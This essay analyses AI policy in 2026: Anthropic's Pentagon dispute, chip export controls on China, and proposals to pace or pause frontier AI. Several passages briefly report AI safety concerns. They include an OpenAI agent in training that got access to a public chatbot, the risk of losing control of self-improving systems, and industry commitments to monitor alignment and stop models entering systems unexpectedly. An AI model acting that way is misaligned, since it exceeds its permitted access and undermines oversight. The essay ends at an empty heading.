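### Anthropic and the Pentagon

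Anthropic seemed well placed for such a relationship. It had argued for an American lead for longer and in more detail than its rivals, and Claude was already running on classified networks. But it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. These limits closely match the exceptions Amodei had already made to his support for AI in national defence.

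In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government is already allowed to collect. Both sides had a point, since elected governments should control their armed forces and no company has to sell a product for every legal purpose.

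Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Amodei refused the day before, in a statement that emphasized Anthropic's actions against China. He wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had pressed for controls on chips. On the 27th Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said that the agreement contained the same two prohibitions, but critics replied that its wording relied heavily on existing law, which was the point in dispute.

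Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the president's order and Hegseth's declaration while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate Pentagon designation made under another law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies during the litigation. Anthropic still joined other companies in signing the White House Accord in September.

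The dispute shows a weakness in relying on the China argument to build good relations with the government. If democracies must not fall behind China's armed forces, the Pentagon can conclude that it needs the best models without conditions. Anthropic's limits are based on a different belief, that a democratic government can also misuse AI. A company that wants the government to share that belief has to argue for it separately, and Anthropic's record on China did not help it in February 2026.

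### Sincerity and convenience

The companies reply that they mean what they say about China. In *Winning the AI Race*, testimony to the Senate in May 2025, Smith (2025) said AI would shape how the country competes, prospers and stays secure. An executive can believe this and also profit from it. Self-interest may even produce the belief, since people readily accept ideas that flatter their work. It is therefore more useful to ask what a sincere company would do that an insincere one would not.

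A company that sincerely believes the argument from competition with China should accept losses when acting on it requires them. Anthropic did so when it cut off customers with Chinese owners, if its estimate of the lost revenue is right. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence of sincerity, because Nvidia bears the cost and the controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Refusing the Pentagon's terms was also expensive, but it shows Anthropic's commitment to the two limits more than its concern about China, since a company that cared only about beating China would have signed.

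Meta's submission is weaker. If Chinese AI endangers democracy, publishing weights that Chinese developers and military researchers can download has a downside, which the submission should have weighed. Meta could coherently answer that restricting American open models would only push the world towards Chinese ones, but it would then be recommending what it was already doing.

OpenAI wanted fair use before DeepSeek became famous, which suggests that DeepSeek was a convenient addition to its argument. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because honest people also cite new evidence for opinions they already hold. A better test is whether a company changes its requests when the evidence about China changes. No company has said how large the US lead would have to be before it would accept state safety laws, but OpenAI could name a figure and keep to it.

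Companies' internal documents would be better evidence than their public ones of whether concern about China affects their conduct. It does if executives discuss Chinese progress in private when they decide how to secure their models or when to release them, and it probably does not if they mention China only in drafts for Congress. Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public.

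## The dispute over selling chips to China

Executives who agree that the United States must lead in AI disagree about whether China should be able to buy AI chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants the government to block the sales. Nvidia, which designs the chips, spent years asking for permission to sell them. Each company says its policy would keep America ahead, but Anthropic is thinking mainly of the companies that build models, while Nvidia is thinking mainly of those that build hardware.

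### Changing rules, 2022 to 2026

The United States restricted chipmaking machines first, working with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, out of China. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, former White House official Feith (2026) calls this the clearest success of American export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further by restricting advanced chips, the computers that contain them and more of the equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

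Nvidia kept selling to China by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on one of these chips, the H800. After BIS revised the limits in October 2023, Nvidia offered China another chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted more chipmaking tools and put companies from across China's chip industry on the Entity List, according to The Cairo Review.

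Policy has been less consistent since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. The administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers.

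BIS wrote this decision into its rules in January 2026. It now judges each application separately instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, and independent testers in the United States must check the chips. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the country.

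### What has reached China

China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. But most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

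By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, that about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. It also said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

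These figures are hard to reconcile. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in mainland China. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the reported stockpile. Nvidia may not have booked the remaining sales in that quarter, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the stockpile.

If the stockpile of H200s is real, releasing it would add about 30 per cent to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Independent analysts estimate that smugglers had by then brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have about the same processing power as H200s. That was about a third of the country's total, which implies a total equal to around two million H100s. A government that thought a few months would decide who dominated the world would probably not leave the stockpile in Hong Kong, unless it had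 better chips coming from elsewhere.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened controls on China. Chinese companies could apparently also buy restricted chips through their foreign subsidiaries, because dropping the Diffusion Rule had left a gap. BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

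The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers renting. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

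Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But the rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the government was split. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

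### The case for withholding chips

Feith and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra make much the same argument:

1. Computing power largely decides who leads in AI.
2. China has too little of it and cannot soon make enough.
3. The United States and its allies can stop China from getting the rest elsewhere.
4. Withholding chips therefore preserves the American lead.

AI also requires engineers, money, data and electricity, and China has plenty of most of these. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) therefore argues that chips and the tools for making them are the most important factor that Washington can control. This is easier to defend than the claim that chips decide everything, because Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing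 power alone would predict.

The evidence that China is short of chips is strong. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. In 2026 Huawei will probably make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. These estimates come from American think tanks, and one of the sources is an article that argues for keeping the controls. But leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also named the chip shortage as their main constraint, even though admitting this makes their companies look weaker. The price of an H200 server in mainland China also tripled in a year, though Beijing's own limits on imports must have contributed to that.

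Controls on equipment keep China from making enough chips. Without EUV machines, its factories struggle to produce advanced chips in quantity. But Chinese companies still buy large amounts of less advanced equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American suppliers that ship from other countries. Feith and Chhabra both think equipment matters more in the long run than finished chips. A shipment of chips adds to China's computing power once, while a factory can keep producing them for years.

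The claim that America can keep China from getting chips elsewhere has the weakest support. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. They cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips, rented them or bought them through a subsidiary abroad.

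Feith replies that nobody would smuggle chips if the controls had no effect. Smuggling does show that the controls make chips scarce, but it also shows that some chips get past them, and smuggled chips work as well as legal ones. He wants Congress to pass several bills to close the gaps. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to add technical measures for detecting diverted chips, the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip exports into law.

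### The case for selling chips

Nvidia's side of the argument has a different view of what makes a country powerful in AI:

1. Chinese companies will use somebody's AI chips.
2. If they use Nvidia's, their programmers keep writing for its software, and China stays dependent on an American supplier.
3. If they cannot, their money goes to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which use it to develop better chips and eventually compete abroad.
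4. America should therefore sell China chips that are good enough to hold the market but are not its best.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the country whose technology spreads fastest and attracts the most partners will win. He was attacking the Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted sales to countries other than China. Applying his argument to China requires assuming that a rival that buys American chips becomes a dependent customer rather than just a stronger rival. Kessler argued directly for sales to China in January 2026, saying that selling it H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

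Nvidia wanted to sell China more than the fourth step recommends. It once asked for permission to sell its Blackwell chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies want American chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The H200 remains attractive for training partly because of Nvidia's software, which is the kind of dependence Nvidia had in mind.

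But Beijing does not want that dependence, and it controls what enters the country. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running models after training). This policy lets China import American chips where it has no good substitute and keep the rest of the market for its own industry. Selling China more chips would speed up its AI development without doing much to keep it dependent.

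Bans may also do less to fund Huawei's progress than Nvidia argues. If Chinese companies are as short of chips as both sides believe, Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia competes with it. More money would help Huawei only if it could use the money to make more or better chips, which it cannot easily do without EUV machines. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if China developed its own advanced chipmaking tools or the export controls on those tools failed.

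Feith goes further and denies that controls drive China's efforts to replace foreign technology. He notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, and that its push for self-reliance is much older than the chip controls. These examples show that China would have tried to make its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that American restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

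The choice between the two policies therefore depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes within a year or two, as Amodei expects, China's computing power today matters more than the state of its chip industry in the 2030s. If it takes longer, a policy that hastens the rise of a Chinese rival to Nvidia could harm America more than it helps. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that some supporters of the controls admit the controls could take a decade to produce a clear advantage. He expects China's chip industry to have made huge progress by then.

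### Did the controls encourage open-weight models?

Jin and colleagues examined whether the controls also pushed Chinese developers towards open-weight models and open software, which the United States cannot easily cut off. They counted how often people copied projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy decisions. The decisions were the chip controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which funded the American chip industry. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity.

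After the decisions, weekly copies of each language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also published relatively more on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models. The results are consistent with the controls making open technology more attractive in China, but the study reports only an association.

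Even the association is uncertain, because the researchers identified each copy's country by the time of day it was made. They counted copies made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so if the researchers did not convert it, their Chinese group includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a popular new model would have attracted Chinese programmers even without the controls. China's government had also been promoting open-source software for years before the first chip controls.

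If the effect is real, it weakens the case for the controls without refuting it. American scientists mention Chinese open models in their papers about as often as Chinese scientists do, so a restriction meant to contain Chinese AI may have helped it spread. But with more chips, Chinese developers might have released even better open models, and the study did not measure how good those models would have been.

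### Who gains from each policy

Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors are weaker. Export controls may also leave more chips for American developers to buy. The American government also has a financial stake, since it collects a quarter of the value of the H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. Feith helped shape American technology policy towards China in both Trump administrations, so he has a reputation to defend.

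The money at stake is hard to estimate. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times a year of Nvidia's licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies' use of chips outside China brought Nvidia far more revenue than the H200 sales that caused most of the argument, although the forecast presumably also includes the effect of the new licences for five countries.

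Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If so, the controls cost Nvidia little for now, and each advanced chip sold to China is one that a customer elsewhere could have bought.

Both companies have a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to check their claims but does not show which is right. The claims can be checked against Huawei's output, the amount of smuggling and Beijing's import decisions. So far, this evidence supports Anthropic's claim that China is short of chips more than Nvidia's claim that sales would keep China dependent. Anthropic's confidence that Washington can enforce the controls has much less support.

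### Tighter controls and safety cooperation

Amodei wants China to cooperate on AI safety while the United States denies it chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he returned to his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries, and added that its members should coordinate their safety rules. He still hopes that the disadvantages of staying outside will eventually lead the whole world to join, so the controls are meant to encourage cooperation as well as to protect the democracies' lead.

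To join the coalition, China would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, which would require the Chinese Communist Party to change how it governs. The party is unlikely to agree to that in return for chips, especially while it leaves H200s in Hong Kong. China could accept a narrower agreement, for example to report accidents, without joining, but the offer would still come from a government that was restricting its access to technology.

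Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its development, the same objection it made to Amodei's call for a slowdown. After the November rule, its Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". China has carried out such threats before, restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in response to earlier controls. In 2025, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, Washington shelved a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

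Triolo argues that the controls have already blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China. American blacklists also make it harder for some Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. He suggests building trust by easing the controls on some chips used for inference and by admitting Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum. His argument assumes that China would cooperate more if it had more chips, but Chinese companies could also use those chips to catch up faster.

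Washington's decision to allow H200 sales was not a good test of this idea, because it followed trade negotiations and the published conditions did not require China to do anything on AI safety. Amodei's approach has not had a fair test either. To offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments, Washington would have to decide which controls it would lift, and Amodei has so far asked only for stricter ones.

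## Proposals to slow down together

Amodei wants tighter chip controls partly because they would give American companies room to slow down. On 12 September 2026 he proposed that the companies slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. On 30 November he proposed principles for a law that would require them to slow down.

### Pacing, pauses, bans and delayed releases

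Pacing, as Amodei defines it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Growth in capabilities that outruns safety work | Training, research and sales | Amodei's two essays |
| Pause | Training of the most capable models, for a time | Use and sale of existing models | OpenAI's halt to training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 |
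| Ban | AI above a set level, permanently | Less capable AI | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress |
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and use inside the company | Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 |

A pause is easier to check than pacing, because a company is either training its largest models or it isn't, while pacing requires somebody to judge whether safety work has kept up. The terms also overlap. According to Freedom Bunker, Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, said in a CNBC interview that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing". But Anthropic postponed one training run by at least six weeks, which is a short pause in that project, and by 30 November it had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

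### From a conditional pause to pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, which warned that people might lose control of systems able to build their own successors. The company's first proposal was a pause, which it supported only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic would therefore not have to pause until its rivals, including foreign ones, agreed. Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing, and that sceptics could read it as business strategy.

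Willison (2026) quotes an alternative from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not himself want to slow self-improvement. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would probably still advance, contrary to what Howard thought, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. He is more convincing about power, arguing that a company that uses its best model for research while keeping competitors from doing the same will pull further ahead of them.

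Employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing in July. Amodei, a chief executive, adopted the idea in his September essay, which links to the letter at the words "pacing the frontier".

One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Much of the evidence for this came from his own company. Noahpinion describes an open-ended project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on a safety problem by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time, though two people are a very small comparison group. METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, provided better evidence in November. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the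 speed-up. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the estimate is hard for others to check.

### The three steps of September

Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each company would give a team of outside experts, such as one from METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but without them nobody outside a company would know whether it had kept a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

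Next, frontier developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought regulating all American frontier companies would be most effective, because regulation would also cover unwilling companies. For voluntary coordination, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some conversations about safety. Both passages appear in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary in The American Conservative. Whether companies could lawfully agree on a pace without a waiver is disputed.

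Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on this order and expected some steps to be much harder than others.

### What the companies have done since

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support soon after the essay appeared, according to Alberto. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Zuckerberg disagreed and said the laboratories should police themselves, without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

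In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. thezvi, who praised Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, thinks neither company has given evaluators as much access as an employee has. He says real access is expensive and annoying to provide because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

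In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says the pause had a "real competitive cost". It followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent in training got access to a public chatbot, so it is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause without such incidents would be.

Both companies kept releasing models during the autumn. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, but limited Mythos to vetted organisations. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Logan Kilpatrick, one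 of its managers, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Releases are a poor measure of pace, because a company may have trained a model months before customers see it. Freedom Bunker also reports, citing people familiar with internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold. If so, the two companies have held back their products more than their research.

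### Amodei's principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how voluntary steps can contribute to what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads the industry, and that being ahead also speeds the industry up. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits his theory, but Google's busy autumn does not.

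He therefore wants Congress to require what he cannot persuade everyone to do. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though scornful of him, lists his five principles in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
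3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and would block models that passed a threshold without meeting them.

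Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power. He suggests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set them, and would let the center block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

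The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. If each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, even if training took no time. While training still takes months, the wait would have a smaller effect, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The rule would therefore slow development most in the situation Amodei fears, when each generation arrives faster than the last.

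If the waiting period covers only models that are "significantly more capable", a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Anthropic's version applies to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that, a company in second place could use its new model immediately while the leader waited up to 90 days, which would narrow the gap between them.

Anthropic waits only 14 days, which would allow about 26 generations a year by the same calculation. Safety research is exempt. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has a fair reason to do less on its own than it asks of everyone, since a law would delay its American rivals too.

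Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. In the meantime, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

Tech Trenches had objected that outsiders could not confirm the original date, but Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence of a delay. In late October, a month before the essay, the company told investors that it had postponed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did not invent the delay for the essay. However, Anthropic described the delay in the prospectus as a way to protect the model's weights from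 theft, a narrower purpose than letting safety work catch up.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the industry limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold.

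The limit goes further than Amodei's thresholds in one respect. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Altman and Brockman argue that good alignment would not by itself justify building a system far beyond human understanding, because humans could lose control of it even if it was perfectly aligned. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to promise the same.

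OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word piece as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Passing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor what their models do, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

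The idea builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Much recent progress has come from such reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

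Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea". The proposal is much less complete than Amodei's outline, but it does give a clear commercial reason for acting together. OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions, and common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. In October Altman had described to employees three ways the industry might develop AI safely. In one of them, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", or destroys its competitors' chips, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

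### The Trump administration's answer

Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He has argued for milder rules by citing the danger that China will close the gap, and has warned that strict rules could hold back American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

His administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the signatories, while Nvidia is there as the industry's main supplier of chips. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

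| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce how they will introduce controls that monitor alignment and stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

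These measures respond to the Hugging Face attack, and by February outsiders should be able to see whether the companies have met the deadlines. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord's external auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but it has no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor or leaves. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public.

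Congress would have to pass any law, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats take control of both houses in January. Trump could still veto a bill. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel, arguing that large companies can pay for audits and lawyers whose cost would ruin a start-up. The magazine compares the plan to one by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high and designed his scheme for firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine also argues that most AI companies lose money because they have to keep spending to keep up with one another, and that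 agreeing to slow down would let them all spend less.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, attacks Amodei's sincerity, arguing that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries about officials as well as companies. He says Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but has not addressed how to align the regulators who could switch it off.

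Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Whether that is true depends on how a law defines a frontier company. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The laws in California and New York start at 10^26, and today's largest models use about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold in Anthropic's draft. If the critic is right, the draft would cover companies well behind the frontier.

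The most persuasive part of the cartel argument is that slowing down together would save the companies money on research, whatever their motives. But a cartel also needs to keep out cheaper competitors. American customers can already use Chinese open-weight models that cost far less to run, so a group of American companies could not easily raise prices unless the US government blocked those models.

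Anthropic's lobbying is a more serious problem for Amodei. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. The essay takes the opposite position on both points. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

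### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not design its own supervision. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

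He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the salary will sooner or later apply for a job there, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. If the company pays evaluators well enough to prevent this, they depend on it for their income. Accenture, for example, earns an average of $200 million a year from its contract with Anthropic.

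METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points to an indirect connection. Open Philanthropy, which has helped to fund METR, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. These ties are a good reason to want a wider choice of evaluators, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong. METR's November report was unflattering to Anthropic, because it described the company's research as accelerating sharply after the company had called for a slower pace.

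Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay already called regulation the most effective method. By November the two men were closer, as Amodei's proposed law would require evaluators, allow the government to employ them and let officials block a model. This would address Karpf's point about legal force, though a licensed private evaluator could still hope for a job at the company they inspect.

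### Is pacing too weak?

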